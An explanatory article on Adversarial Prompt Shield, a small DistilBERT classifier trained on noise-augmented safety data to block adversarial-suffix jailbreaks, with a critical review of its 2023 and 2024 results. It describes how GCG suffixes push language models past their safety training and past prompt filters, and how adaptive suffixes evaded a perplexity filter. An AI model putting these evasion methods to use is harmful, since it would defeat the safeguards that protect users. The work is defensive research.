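# Adversarial Prompt Shield: a small safety classifier for prompts to language models

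## The problem: nonsense suffixes and the filters that miss them

Adversarial Prompt Shield (APS) is a small text classifier that checks prompts before they reach a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe and blocks the unsafe ones. Jinhwa Kim, Ali Derakhshan and Ian Harris, computer scientists at the University of California, Irvine, designed it specifically to catch harmful requests with strings of gibberish attached. Attackers had learned that adding the gibberish got those requests past the language model's safety training, and often past the filter in front of it as well.

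*Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) presented the first version of Adversarial Prompt Shield. *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2024) kept the design but changed the training data and the way successful attacks are counted, and most of its results differ. The main idea in both papers is to train the classifier on ordinary safety data with meaningless text added to the end (the BAND datasets), so that such text doesn't affect its output.

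### Where the classifier sits

Companies train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the training is imperfect, so many developers add a separate safeguard. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these safeguards, calls them guardrails and sorts them partly by when they act. Some inspect the prompt before the model runs, some monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, and some check the finished answer.

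APS classifies each prompt before it reaches the language model. If the label is "unsafe", the system blocks the prompt without running the model, which saves the computation needed to generate an answer. If the label is "safe", the model receives the prompt and answers as it would without a filter. The drawback of filtering at this stage is that the classifier sees only the prompt, and as Wang and colleagues point out, some attacks hide a harmful aim inside a prompt that looks harmless.

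The main reasons to use a separate classifier are that it costs less and can be repaired faster. APS has 66 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), less than 1% as many as the 7-billion-parameter language models that Kim and colleagues used it to protect. When a new kind of attack appears, a developer can retrain the small model and leave the large one alone. Retraining the large one is expensive and can make its ordinary answers worse. A prompt filter also works in front of a model that somebody else hosts. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) contrasts this with safeguards that read a language model's internal state, which need access to that particular model and have to start running it first.

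By 2026 the usual guard model was a language model. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that current guard models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and take on the order of seconds per check without a graphics processor. Developers who want to check every request still look for something smaller. The smaller model in the *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) family, meant as a low-compute first check on all traffic, has 0.8 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as APS.

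### Jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, through trial and error. The best known, "Do Anything Now", told ChatGPT in ordinary prose to comply with every request. Developers could collect the popular prompts and train their models to resist them.

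Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, explain why automatic attacks on text took longer to arrive than those on images. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can change each number slightly, measure whether the classifier moved toward the wrong answer, and repeat. A program can't make such small changes to text, because it has to swap one whole token (a word or a piece of one) for another. The number of possible combinations is also enormous.

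Andy Zou and colleagues got around this in 2023 with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It uses the internal mathematics of an openly available model to estimate which swaps look promising, tries a random selection of them, keeps what helps, and repeats. The result is an adversarial suffix, a usually meaningless string added to the end of a harmful request that makes the model more likely to comply. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, the suffixes were 20 tokens long.

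Automation produced what Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, describe as an endless supply of attacks. They add that one suffix could work for several harmful requests and several models. It could also transfer to models whose internals the attacker had never had access to. Kim and colleagues cite success rates from the original GCG work of 87.9% on GPT-3.5, 53.6% on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, using prompts developed on two much smaller open models. All three targets are now several generations old, so the figures describe the threat as it stood in 2023. Jain and colleagues estimate that one set of such attacks took 513,000 model evaluations, and that each attack needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than the equivalent for images. But an attacker has to run the search only once to get a suffix, and can then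 post it online.

The suffix can also look absurd without weakening the attack, because nobody in a chat system reads the prompt before the model processes it. A person would recognize a GCG prompt as an attack at once, as Kumar and colleagues observe. Attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, traditionally had to be invisible, on the assumption that a person might see the image.

### Why the filter fails too

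GCG searches for text that works on the language model, without accounting for a separate classifier that screens prompts first. The harmful request also remains in plain English before the gibberish, so one might expect a decent filter to catch it.

Kim and colleagues sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a set compiled by Zou's group, to Falcon, an open 7-billion-parameter model with little safety training. Without a filter, Falcon failed to refuse 61.5% of the plain requests. BAD, an older classifier from Meta's research group, reduced that to 28.3%. Adding GCG suffixes, which were tuned to mislead the language model, raised the rates to 88.7% without a filter and 75.6% with BAD, so most of the requests got past the classifier as well.

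More surprisingly, the suffix didn't have to be tuned to hide a request from this filter. Random words are a poor way to jailbreak a language model, but when the experimenters added ten of them instead of a GCG suffix, the classifier lowered the rate only from 51.5% to 47.7%.

Kim and colleagues attribute these misses to the classifiers' training data. Earlier research had tried to toughen safety classifiers by paying people to write tricky messages and adding those to the training set. Because people write in sentences, the classifiers learned to handle sly or indirect language but had no examples of a blunt request followed by noise. Kim and colleagues thought a small model could fill this gap. They thought less of the other defences available in 2023, chiefly filtering out improbable text and paraphrasing the prompt, because these were likely to burden ordinary users. The training-data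 explanation fits the random-word result well, and it suggests an easy remedy. If any noise can make the classifier miss a harmful request, training it on any noise may be enough to fix the problem.

### How to read the scores

The tests of APS use two kinds of score, one for the classifier alone and one for the classifier and the language model together.

Suppose the classifier, working alone, receives 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are unsafe. It blocks 120, and 80 of those are unsafe.

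- Precision is the share of blocked prompts that deserved blocking: 80 out of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier caught: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Unsafe F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), on a scale of 0 to 100: here 72.7.
- A false positive is a harmless prompt that the classifier blocks. There are 40 here out of 900 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 4.4%.

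F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two are far apart, F1 is close to the lower one, according to Google's guide to these measures. A classifier with perfect precision that caught only 10% of unsafe prompts would have an F1 score of about 18, while the plain average would be 55.

An F1 score on AdvBench does not measure how often a classifier such as APS would block ordinary users' questions. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so a classifier tested on it cannot produce a false positive, and its precision is 100% as long as it blocks something. F1 then depends only on recall, and a classifier that blocked every prompt would score 100.

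The whole system is scored by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that pass the classifier, if there is one, and also get a harmful answer from the model. If 100 attack prompts arrive, the classifier passes 30 and the model gives harmful answers to 20 of those, the ASR is 20%. Wang and colleagues write the condition as a logical "and", since the attacker has to beat both layers. They also report the share that passes the classifier (30% in the example), which is useful because the ASR alone doesn't show whether a low score comes from a good filter or from a language model that would have refused anyway. The ASR also depends on the rule used to decide what counts as a harmful answer.

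An attacker designs an adaptive attack to beat the defence as well as the model behind it. One filter tested by Jain and colleagues looks for improbable text in short stretches of the prompt, and it caught every ordinary GCG suffix. When they changed the search to also reward probable-looking suffixes, about 20% got past the filter, although the suffixes also became weaker against the language model.

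### Two versions, two headline numbers

The preprint appeared on 31 October 2023, about three months after the GCG paper. The second version came out on 20 June 2024 in the proceedings of the Eighth Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms. Jinhwa Kim and Harris had worked together before on software to detect predators in online conversations (2020), and they returned to jailbreaks in 2026 with Context Filtering, a method that removes misleading context from a prompt before the model processes it.

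The abstract's headline figure for how far APS can lower the attack success rate fell from "up to 60%" in the 2023 version to "up to 44.9%" in the 2024 version, so someone who reads only the abstracts could conclude that the classifier got worse. Both figures are for Falcon under attack with GCG suffixes, and both are the difference in percentage points between the rate without APS and the rate with it.

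| | 2023 preprint | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon's ASR without a classifier | 88.7% | 44.9% |
| Falcon's ASR with the best APS variant | 28.0% | 0.0% |
| Difference in percentage points | 60.7 | 44.9 |
| What counts as a successful attack | any reply without one of 29 stock refusal phrases | a reply that a trained judge model labels harmful |
| AdvBench requests in the training data | no | yes, with suffixes added |

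In the later paper, from 2024, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 44.9% to zero. The ASR fell by more percentage points in the preprint, but that was only 68% of its starting value, so the defence in the later paper was more complete.

That doesn't show how much better the second classifier is, because the measurement also changed. With GCG suffixes and no classifier, the ASR for Vicuna, another of the three language models tested, was 90.8% in the preprint and 25.0% in the workshop paper, even though the model release and attack method were the same. Most of the drop probably comes from the stricter test of success. In 2023, a rambling or irrelevant reply counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal, but a competent judge would not count it. Kim and colleagues also let the models write up to 512 tokens the second time, instead of 100, which gives the judge more text to assess.

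The change in training data, however, made the 2024 test easier. The 2023 preprint used AdvBench only for testing, so the classifier had to recognise requests from a collection it had not been trained on. The 2024 paper trained the classifier on AdvBench requests with suffixes attached, then tested it on the same collection with other suffixes. The 0.0% is good evidence that a new suffix no longer hides a familiar kind of request, but the preprint's 28.0% is more informative about unfamiliar requests.

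## How the classifier and its noisy training data work

APS consists of a general-purpose text encoder, which other researchers had already trained, and two small layers that turn the encoder's output into one number. The novelty is mostly in the training data rather than the design.

### From a dialogue to a label

If a user sends the eleventh message in a conversation with an assistant, APS keeps that message, which it has to classify, and the seven before it, and drops the first three.

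The earlier messages matter because some text is offensive only as a reply. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one person says they love to read and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count.

Next, the software puts "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each of the eight messages and joins them into a single text. A prompt with no history gets the "Human:" label.

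The speaker labels have to be in the text because APS uses DistilBERT, a compressed BERT that lacks the original's signal for which of two passages a token belongs to. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an encoder that can attach this signal to each token, and Dinan and colleagues used it to separate the message under review from the conversation before it. Access to the earlier conversation raised their classifier's F1 score for offensive messages by 7.4 points with the signal and 3.7 points without it. In APS, only the order of the text and the speaker labels distinguish the last message from the others.

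A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 30,000, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. It also adds a special classification token, CLS, at the front. DistilBERT represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and updates the vectors in six successive layers. In every layer, a token's vector can take in information from the tokens on both sides of it. CLS doesn't stand for any word, so its vector can serve as a summary of the whole text. Devlin and colleagues used the final CLS vector this way for classification, though they note that it isn't a meaningful summary without further training.

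APS takes this final vector, h, and computes p, the estimated probability that the latest message is unsafe:

p = σ(w₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The formula is easiest to follow from the inside out.

- W₁ is a table of learned weights and b₁ a list of learned offsets. Together they form the first layer, which computes many different weighted sums of the numbers in h.
- ReLU replaces every negative sum with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. Without this step, the two layers would amount to a single weighted sum.
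- w₂ is another list of weights and b₂ a single offset. They combine the results into one score, z.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which converts any score into a number between 0 and 1.

A score of −3 gives a probability of 0.05, and a score of 2 gives 0.88. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, APS would pass the first message and block the second.

All the information that the last two layers receive about the dialogue has to fit into h. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of BERT classifiers and tries to enrich the CLS vector with information from other tokens and earlier layers. In APS, the 768 numbers in h may have to represent a short harmful request along with seven older messages and a string of gibberish. This could partly explain why noise disturbs classifiers of this kind, although Kim and colleagues didn't test it.

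The classifier is small and fast because it is built on DistilBERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, trained a model with half of BERT's layers to reproduce the full model's predictions. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, runs 60% faster, and keeps 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks. Kim and colleagues give the same 66 million for the whole of APS, so the two layers they added must be tiny. Kumar and colleagues also used DistilBERT for their defence, erase-and-check. Encoder classifiers are still used for quick decisions. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts specialised decision models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, compared with half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

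### How training sets the weights

Each training example has a label y, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* specifies a class-weighted cross-entropy loss. For N examples, its general form is:

L = −(1/N) Σ [α₁ yᵢ log pᵢ + α₀ (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

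Only one of the two terms counts for any example, because either y or 1 − y is zero. Ignoring the weights α, an unsafe message with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the sum than mild ones.

The class weights α₁ and α₀ compensate for safe examples heavily outnumbering unsafe ones. Without them, a classifier could keep its loss fairly low by leaning towards "safe" whenever it was uncertain. Setting α₁ to four times α₀ would make a missed unsafe message add four times as much to the loss as an equally bad error on a safe message. A common choice is to match the ratio of the class sizes, but Kim and colleagues don't say which weights they used. A heavier weight on the unsafe class also makes the classifier more likely to block users' harmless prompts.

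Two further measures limit overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. The first, dropout, sets a random 30% of the first layer's values to zero at each training step, so the classifier can't depend on a handful of them. Dropout is switched off when the classifier is in use. The second, early stopping, ends training once the unsafe F1 score on a separate validation set stops improving.

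Kim and colleagues took the stopping rule from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). An experiment by Dinan and colleagues shows why a score for the unsafe class is a better guide than an average over both classes. They tested a simple word-averaging model on Wikipedia comments, about nine in ten of which were safe. Its average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 94.8, but its F1 on the offensive class alone was 71.4.

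### Does APS need eight messages?

To choose the number of messages, Kim and colleagues trained the classifier with four, six and eight messages and compared the unsafe F1 scores on seven test sets. Eight had the highest average. The last column below leaves out AdvBench.

| Messages kept | Average of all seven | AdvBench | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| 6 | 76.5 | 87.6 | 74.7 |
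| 8 | 77.1 | 92.0 | 74.6 |

About four fifths of the gain from lengthening the window from four messages to eight comes from AdvBench. Every AdvBench prompt is a single message with no history, so a longer window adds no input at test time. Either the longer window changed what the classifier learned in training, or part of the gain came from chance differences between training runs. Without AdvBench, a window of six messages does as well as one of eight.

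The 2024 paper weights the same results by test set size, which reduces AdvBench's influence. The weighted averages rise only from 72.7 to 73.9. Xu and colleagues had run a similar test on their own classifier and found little difference between lengths, with four messages performing best overall. Eight messages is a reasonable setting, but the evidence that it works better than six is weak.

### The four training corpora

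Before adding noise, Kim and colleagues assembled about 431,000 labelled examples from four existing collections. The counts below include the validation and test sets.

| Corpus | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia Toxic Comments | 201,081 | 22,468 | 10% |
| Build-it Break-it Fix-it (three sets) | 81,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 47,942 | 30,932 | 39% |
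| Anthropic red-team attempts | 16,475 | 22,486 | 58% |

Wikipedia Toxic Comments comes from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The labels originally distinguished several kinds of abuse, such as threats and insults, but the version for safety classifiers merges them into one unsafe class.

Dinan and colleagues built the three sets of Build-it Break-it Fix-it with paid online workers. For the standard set, the workers wrote offensive messages. For the adversarial set, they had to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on the successful messages before the next round. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages but in at most 2.6% of those from any adversarial round. In the multi-turn set, the offensive message continues a conversation. The safe examples in all three sets are small talk between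 people getting to know each other.

Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains 5,784 conversations in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive. Messages from both sides are labeled, and the bots wrote about a third of the offensive ones.

The fourth corpus is the closest to the requests that APS has to stop. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 workers try to make Anthropic's AI assistants behave badly, and published 38,961 attempts. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attempts, so the attacks are probably less varied than the total suggests.

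The labels in this corpus fit a prompt filter poorly. After each conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Kim and colleagues labelled completely failed attacks, rated 0, as "safe" and all others as "unsafe". But the rating describes the assistant's behaviour, so if an attacker asked for something dangerous and the assistant firmly refused, the conversation could enter the training data as safe, although a prompt filter should have blocked the request. The damage is probably limited, because this corpus supplies only about 5% of the safe examples.

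A larger gap is the shortage of ordinary instructions among the safe examples. People mostly ask a chat model to do things like fix some code or shorten a letter, but 81% of the safe examples are Wikipedia discussions and small talk. The classifier had few chances to learn that such requests are usually harmless.

### Adding noise without changing the label

Kim and colleagues call their noisy versions of these corpora Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue (BAND). The method is a form of data augmentation, which means making extra training examples by altering existing ones. For each text x with label y, they append a noise string s and keep the label:

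(x, y) → (x + s, y)

In a longer dialogue, the noise goes at the end of the last message. The classifier trains on both the original and the noisy copy.

For example, a noisy copy of the harmless question "How long should bread dough rest?" might read "How long should bread dough rest? lantern oblique gravel ferry mustard quorum thimble basalt whisper canoe". It's still a question about bread, so it keeps the label "safe". Suppose the classifier hasn't been trained on such noise, and the added words raise p, its estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe, from 0.05 to 0.40. Ignoring the class weights, the loss on this example rises from 0.05 to 0.51, and training will adjust the classifier's weights to reduce it.

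Now suppose the data also contain an insult, and that ten random words lower its p from 0.95 to 0.40. The loss rises from 0.05 to 0.92. If the classifier learned to treat noise as a sign of safety, it would do better on the bread question and worse on the insult. Treating noise as a sign of danger would have the opposite effect. To do well on both, it has to base its prediction mostly on the rest of the text.

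The random string s is independent of the label y, so P(y = 1 | s) = P(y = 1). Knowing the suffix doesn't help predict whether the original text was unsafe. The words also change from one example to the next, so memorising particular strings is of little use.

The argument applies only to the kind of noise in the training data. BAND always puts its noise at the end, so a classifier could learn to ignore odd text there but still fail when the same text comes first or in the middle of a sentence. Kim and colleagues suggest placing noise at random positions as a next step.

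### From random words to cheap imitations of an attack

The 2023 version had three kinds of noise, and Kim and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each. Random adds ten words from the online dictionary Wordnik. WP_10 adds ten items, each equally likely to be a word or a punctuation mark, and WP_20 adds twenty. Real GCG suffixes are full of punctuation, partly because the search starts from a row of exclamation marks, so the WP variants resemble them more than Random does.

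In 2024 they reduced the set to two methods. They say the new Random method chooses twenty strings, but their printed examples have ten items, a mix of rare words and punctuation. Judging by those examples, it is more like the old WP_10 than the old Random.

The other method, Pseudo Attack, is based on GCG. GCG changes one token at a time for up to 500 steps, while Pseudo Attack changes the whole suffix in a single step and keeps the seven most promising results for each prompt. Kim and colleagues accept that these suffixes may be weaker against a language model than finished GCG suffixes. That may not matter much for training a classifier, as long as the text looks similar. One visible difference is that GCG often leaves some of the original exclamation marks in place, while Pseudo Attack replaces them all.

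The methods differ greatly in speed. On a workstation with one professional graphics card, a Random suffix took less than 0.1 seconds to make. A Pseudo Attack suffix took 1.75 to 2.5 seconds, depending on the language model used to compute it, and a GCG suffix took 61 to 102 seconds.

At the speeds measured with Vicuna, generating seven suffixes for each of the 520 AdvBench requests would take a little under two hours with Pseudo Attack and about 100 hours with GCG. The GCG run is still feasible on one card, and Kim and colleagues did train a comparison classifier on genuine GCG suffixes. Random noise saves more time. At less than 0.1 seconds each, suffixes for all 431,000 examples would take under 12 hours, while GCG would need well over a year at Vicuna's speed, even if it could run on all of them.

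GCG and Pseudo Attack both need a target, a harmful answer that the suffix is meant to draw out of the language model. AdvBench supplies such targets, but a remark about someone's weekend has none. Kim and colleagues therefore used Pseudo Attack only on AdvBench, which they added to the training data in 2024, and used Random noise on everything else.

### A possible shortcut

This division of the data undermines the argument for BAND. Random suffixes appear on both safe and unsafe text, so they carry no information about the label. But Pseudo Attack suffixes appear only on AdvBench prompts, which are all harmful, so every training example with one is labeled unsafe.

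The classifier could therefore reduce its loss by learning to recognise the suffix and ignoring the request before it. It would then score very well on a test where every prompt with an optimised suffix is harmful. But it could also block a harmless question because the user had pasted in a corrupted file or a garbled error message.

Kim and colleagues didn't test for this. Their noisy test sets include safe text only with Random suffixes, and their tests with Pseudo Attack and GCG suffixes use only AdvBench. The classifier trained only with Random noise also stopped nearly all the GCG prompts, which is some evidence that the shortcut isn't needed, but the Pseudo Attack version could still use it.

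Fixing this would take almost no work, because a developer can copy a finished suffix from a harmful request onto the question about bread dough and label the result "safe". If safe and unsafe examples received these suffixes at the same rate, the suffix would again carry no information about the label. A developer could also hold such copies back from training and use them to measure how often the present classifier blocks a harmless question because of its ending.

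## What the authors measured, and how far the numbers can be trusted

Kim and colleagues compared APS with two existing safety classifiers, first on labelled text and then in front of three language models under attack. Neither of the existing classifiers was designed for requests like those in AdvBench, so some of APS's better results were easier to achieve than they look.

### The two rivals

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) presented the BAD classifier in *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* to stop chatbots from producing offensive language. The classifier has 311 million parameters, almost five times as many as APS. They trained it first on Reddit text and then on safety data, including the conversations in which paid workers provoked chatbots. In their system, the classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flagged either, the chatbot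 switched to a random safe topic. They were mainly concerned with insults and hate speech in social conversation. AdvBench requests, which ask for things like malware or advice on manipulating stock prices, usually contain neither.

To test how the smaller encoder affects performance, Kim and colleagues trained a basic APS on what they describe as the same data used to train BAD. Its unsafe F1 score averaged 69.3, against 72.3 for BAD, which has about five times as many parameters. The data may not match exactly, because the training command that Xu and colleagues published with BAD omits the multi-turn set of Build-it Break-it Fix-it, the only set on which the basic APS beat BAD (58.2 to 49.7).

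The other system compared, OpenAI's Moderation API, is a free service that checks text for categories of harm such as hate, violence and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't publish the model, so outsiders can't retrain it with noisy data. The version in these tests is no longer available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its text-only moderation models on 27 October 2025 and recommended the newer omni-moderation model instead.

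OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced this successor, which builds on GPT-4o and adds two categories for instructions for wrongdoing, with and without violence. OpenAI's example is "how to shoplift". Many AdvBench requests are of this kind, so the old version probably scored poorly on them in large part because it lacked these categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that the new model scored 0.747 and 0.725 on the two categories, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Those tests date from September 2024 and don't report results for adversarial suffixes separately, so we can't tell from them whether the successor would do better against GCG.

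OpenAI also advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policies instead of blocking automatically, but the APS experiments blocked every prompt that the moderation service flagged.

The old service seems to have changed even between the two versions of the APS work. Its F1 score on plain AdvBench requests rose from 12.6 to 19.4, and its score on Wikipedia comments fell from 74.8 to 62.1. BAD, a fixed model that anyone can download, scored the same on the clean text both times.

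### Scores on clean and noisy text

The classification tests use AdvBench and six test sets from the four training corpora. Each classifier labels the original text and then a copy with a random suffix. These are the average unsafe F1 scores:

| Classifier | 2023 clean | 2023 noisy | 2024 clean | 2024 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD | 72.3 | 39.6 | 70.5 | 47.2 |
| Moderation API | 38.9 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |
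| APS without BAND | 77.1 | 52.6 | 73.9 | 60.4 |
| APS Random | 75.2 | 74.2 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| APS WP_20 | 75.0 | 73.3 | – | – |
| APS Pseudo | – | – | 73.4 | 73.2 |

In 2023, adding ten random words reduced BAD's score by almost half. APS lost about a third of its score when trained without noisy data, so the new encoder and the extra red-team data didn't solve the problem. Training APS on BAND reduced the loss to between one and three points, depending on the kind of noise in the training data. The Moderation API's score barely changed, but it started much lower.

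BAD coped worse with noise in 2024 than in 2023, even though its average score under noise was higher (47.2, compared with 39.6). The 2024 averages give larger test sets more weight, and Wikipedia comments make up about half of all the examples. Noise hardly affects BAD's score on those comments, which rose slightly from 66.0 to 68.9. A plain average of the seven noisy scores in 2024, calculated as in 2023, would be 33.5.

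The change in the noise probably explains the larger drop. The 2023 test added only words, while the printed examples from 2024 mix words with punctuation, which seems to disturb these classifiers more than stray words do. The scores for APS without BAND support this. It is probably the same trained model in both versions, because its seven clean scores are identical, yet its F1 score on noisy AdvBench requests fell from 78.1 with the old suffixes to 42.6 with the new ones.

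APS Random performed equally well on noisy prompts in both papers. Its unweighted average on six noisy sets was 73.7 in 2023 and 73.6 in 2024, leaving out AdvBench, which Kim and colleagues moved into the training data in 2024. This is the most dependable result in either paper, but the test was fairly easy. The same method produced the noise for training and testing, so the classifier had already seen this kind of suffix, though not the same words.

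### How many requests each classifier caught

On AdvBench, the F1 score converts directly into the share of harmful requests that a classifier caught. The set has no safe prompts, so precision is 1, and with F1 and recall R written as fractions:

F1 = 2R ÷ (1 + R)

Multiplying out gives F1 + F1 × R = 2R, and so:

R = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

BAD's score fell from 73.5 to 15.9 when the 2023 experiment added ten random words. Its recall was therefore 0.735 ÷ 1.265, or 58%, before the noise, and 0.159 ÷ 1.841, or 9%, after it. Out of 520 requests, it caught 302 in their plain form and 45 with the random words attached. The same conversion for the other classifiers in *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* gives:

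| Classifier (2023) | Plain requests caught | Caught with ten random words |
|---|---|---|
| BAD | 58% | 9% |
| Moderation API | 7% | 8% |
| APS without BAND | 86% | 64% |
| APS Random | 70% | 63% |
| APS WP_20 | 66% | 65% |

Training on noise made the scores steadier, but on this set mostly by lowering the score on plain requests. APS Random missed 30% of the plain requests, about twice as many as APS without BAND, and caught no more of the noisy ones. The gain in the overall average came from the conversational test sets. For example, on the standard offensive messages with noise, APS without BAND scored 48.1 and APS Random scored 87.9.

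Kim and colleagues call the drop in performance from noisy training marginal. That is fair for the overall average, which fell by two points, and for the six sets other than AdvBench, where the average fell by about half a point, but not for the plain harmful requests that matter most for a chat model. On those requests, the attack success rate (ASR) against Falcon was 9.6% when APS without BAND screened the prompts and 20.4% when APS Random did.

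Some of this difference could be luck, since AdvBench scores also jumped by 30 points when only the length of the message window changed. But all three classifiers with noisy training data did worse than the one without it, so the noisy data probably did hurt performance.

### The 2023 attacks

The attack tests used three open language models: Vicuna, Falcon and Guanaco. Kim and colleagues ran GCG separately for each request and model, so each suffix was tuned to the model it attacked. They didn't use a single universal suffix, because finding one takes more than ten days on several high-end graphics processors. The models always picked their most likely answer, so their replies didn't vary by chance.

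With GCG suffixes attached, the ASRs in the preprint were:

| Classifier (2023) | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 88.7% | 61.3% |
| BAD | 83.7% | 75.6% | 54.8% |
| Moderation API | 84.6% | 82.9% | 57.3% |
| APS without BAND | 67.0% | 51.7% | 43.5% |
| APS Random | 61.3% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| APS WP_10 | 48.5% | 38.5% | 26.3% |
| APS WP_20 | 40.0% | 28.0% | 24.8% |

None of these classifiers had trained on AdvBench or on a GCG suffix, so this tests whether training on easily generated noise transfers to an optimised attack. The noise helped on all three models, and it helped more when its length and punctuation were closer to those of a GCG suffix. A developer who doesn't know what the next attack will look like therefore can't rely on getting the result in the bottom row.

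BAND accounts for only part of the improvement. Falcon's rate fell by 60.7 percentage points in total, 37 from APS without BAND and the other 23.7 from adding BAND's noisy training data. On Vicuna and Guanaco, BAND accounted for slightly more than half of the total fall.

The 2023 figures also don't support Kim and colleagues' inference that OpenAI had tuned its Moderation API to handle random disruption. OpenAI updated the API on 25 August 2023, a few weeks after the GCG attack became public. With the API screening requests, Falcon's ASR fell from 59.4% on plain requests to 49.2% on requests with random words, which they took as evidence of the tuning. But Falcon's ASR without any classifier fell by almost the same amount, from 61.5% to 51.5%, so the drop came mostly from the random words confusing the language model.

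### A better judge, with problems of its own

After the 2023 experiments, Kim and colleagues read 100 of Vicuna's replies and found that their rule, which looked only for stock refusal phrases, had mislabelled about 27 of them.

In 11 cases the rule counted a harmless reply as a success. Vicuna gave advice on training and supervision when asked to teach children how to use firearms, and produced a list of cat-themed titles when asked about manipulating stock prices. Other replies began with "Sure, here's" and then supplied nothing. In the remaining 16 cases the rule counted a harmful reply as a failure. In one example, the model wrote code for exploiting a software weakness and added a warning that doing so was illegal.

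For the 2024 paper, Kim and colleagues replaced the phrase list with another text encoder, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to judge whether a reply is harmful. In those researchers' comparison, this version was more accurate than rules or large language models.

The hand check gave no reason to expect Vicuna's unprotected ASR to fall as far as it did with the new judge, from 90.8% to 25.0%. Its corrections went in both directions and would have added five successes to the sample overall. The sample probably included replies to prompts without GCG suffixes, though, because 16 replies wrongly labelled as failures would be a lot for a set in which only about 9% of attacks failed. GCG may also have produced many replies that counted as successes but contained nothing harmful. Its search stopped once the model seemed to be jailbroken, and if the program checked this with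 a similar list of refusal phrases, some suffixes would only have suppressed the refusal. The new judge may also miss harmful replies. Kim and colleagues didn't repeat their hand check with it, so the true ASRs remain uncertain in both versions.

Comparing APS with BAD, which hadn't changed between 2023 and 2024, partly solves this problem. Dividing the ASR with a classifier by the ASR without one gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifier let through. For BAD, that share was between 85% and 92% in 2023 and about 91% on every model in 2024, so the new judge hardly affected it. For APS, the share fell from between 32% and 44% with WP_20 in 2023 to at most 8% with either of the 2024 versions. Most of that improvement must come from the new classifiers' training, not from the new judge.

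### The 2024 attacks and the GCG control

The 2024 paper drops WP_10 and WP_20 and adds APS Pseudo, whose training data include the cheap, partly optimised suffixes. It also adds a control called GCG CLS, which has the same training data except that its AdvBench prompts carry genuine GCG suffixes. The control shows what a developer would gain by paying for the real attack data. Against GCG suffixes, the ASRs were:

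| Classifier (2024) | Vicuna | Falcon | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 44.9% | 35.6% |
| BAD | 22.8% | 41.0% | 32.3% |
| Moderation API | 22.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% |
| APS Random | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| APS Pseudo | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG CLS | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

APS Pseudo did as well as the control, GCG CLS, although its training suffixes took far less computation to make. It did slightly better on suffixes of that kind, stopping all of them while GCG CLS let through up to 3.2%. Real GCG suffixes therefore seem to add little once a developer has a set of harmful requests to train on.

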